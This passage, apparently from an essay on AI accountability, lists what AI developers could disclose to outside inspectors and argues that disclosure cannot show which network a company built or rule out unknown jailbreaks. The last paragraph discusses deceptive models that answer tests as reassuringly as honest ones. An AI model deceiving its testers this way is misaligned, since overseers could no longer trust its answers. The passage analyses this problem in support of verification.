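- the sources of its training data, and the rules for choosing, filtering and labelling them;
- the system prompt, and any software that changes what users type or what they see;
- the results of its safety tests, including the bad ones, early enough for outsiders to respond;
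- error rates for different groups of people and different conditions of use;
- records of failures after release;
- evidence that a score measures what its name suggests;
- the reasons for releasing the model, and the uses for which the company considers it unfit.

Some of this could expose personal data, trade secrets or ways to misuse a model, so a developer might show it to independent inspectors instead of publishing it. Trask (2023) told senators in *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that policymakers, companies and experts agreed that outside parties need to verify the safety of AI systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach.

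Full disclosure of this kind would still not affect the meaning claim. No document about the training data or the tests would show which of the two XOR networks a company had built. A list of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) also does not show that there are no others.

Deception is the hardest case. Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but a deceptive model could give the same reassuring answers as an honest one. To tell them apart, inspectors would need either a situation in which the two behave differently or a reliable way to read their internal workings.
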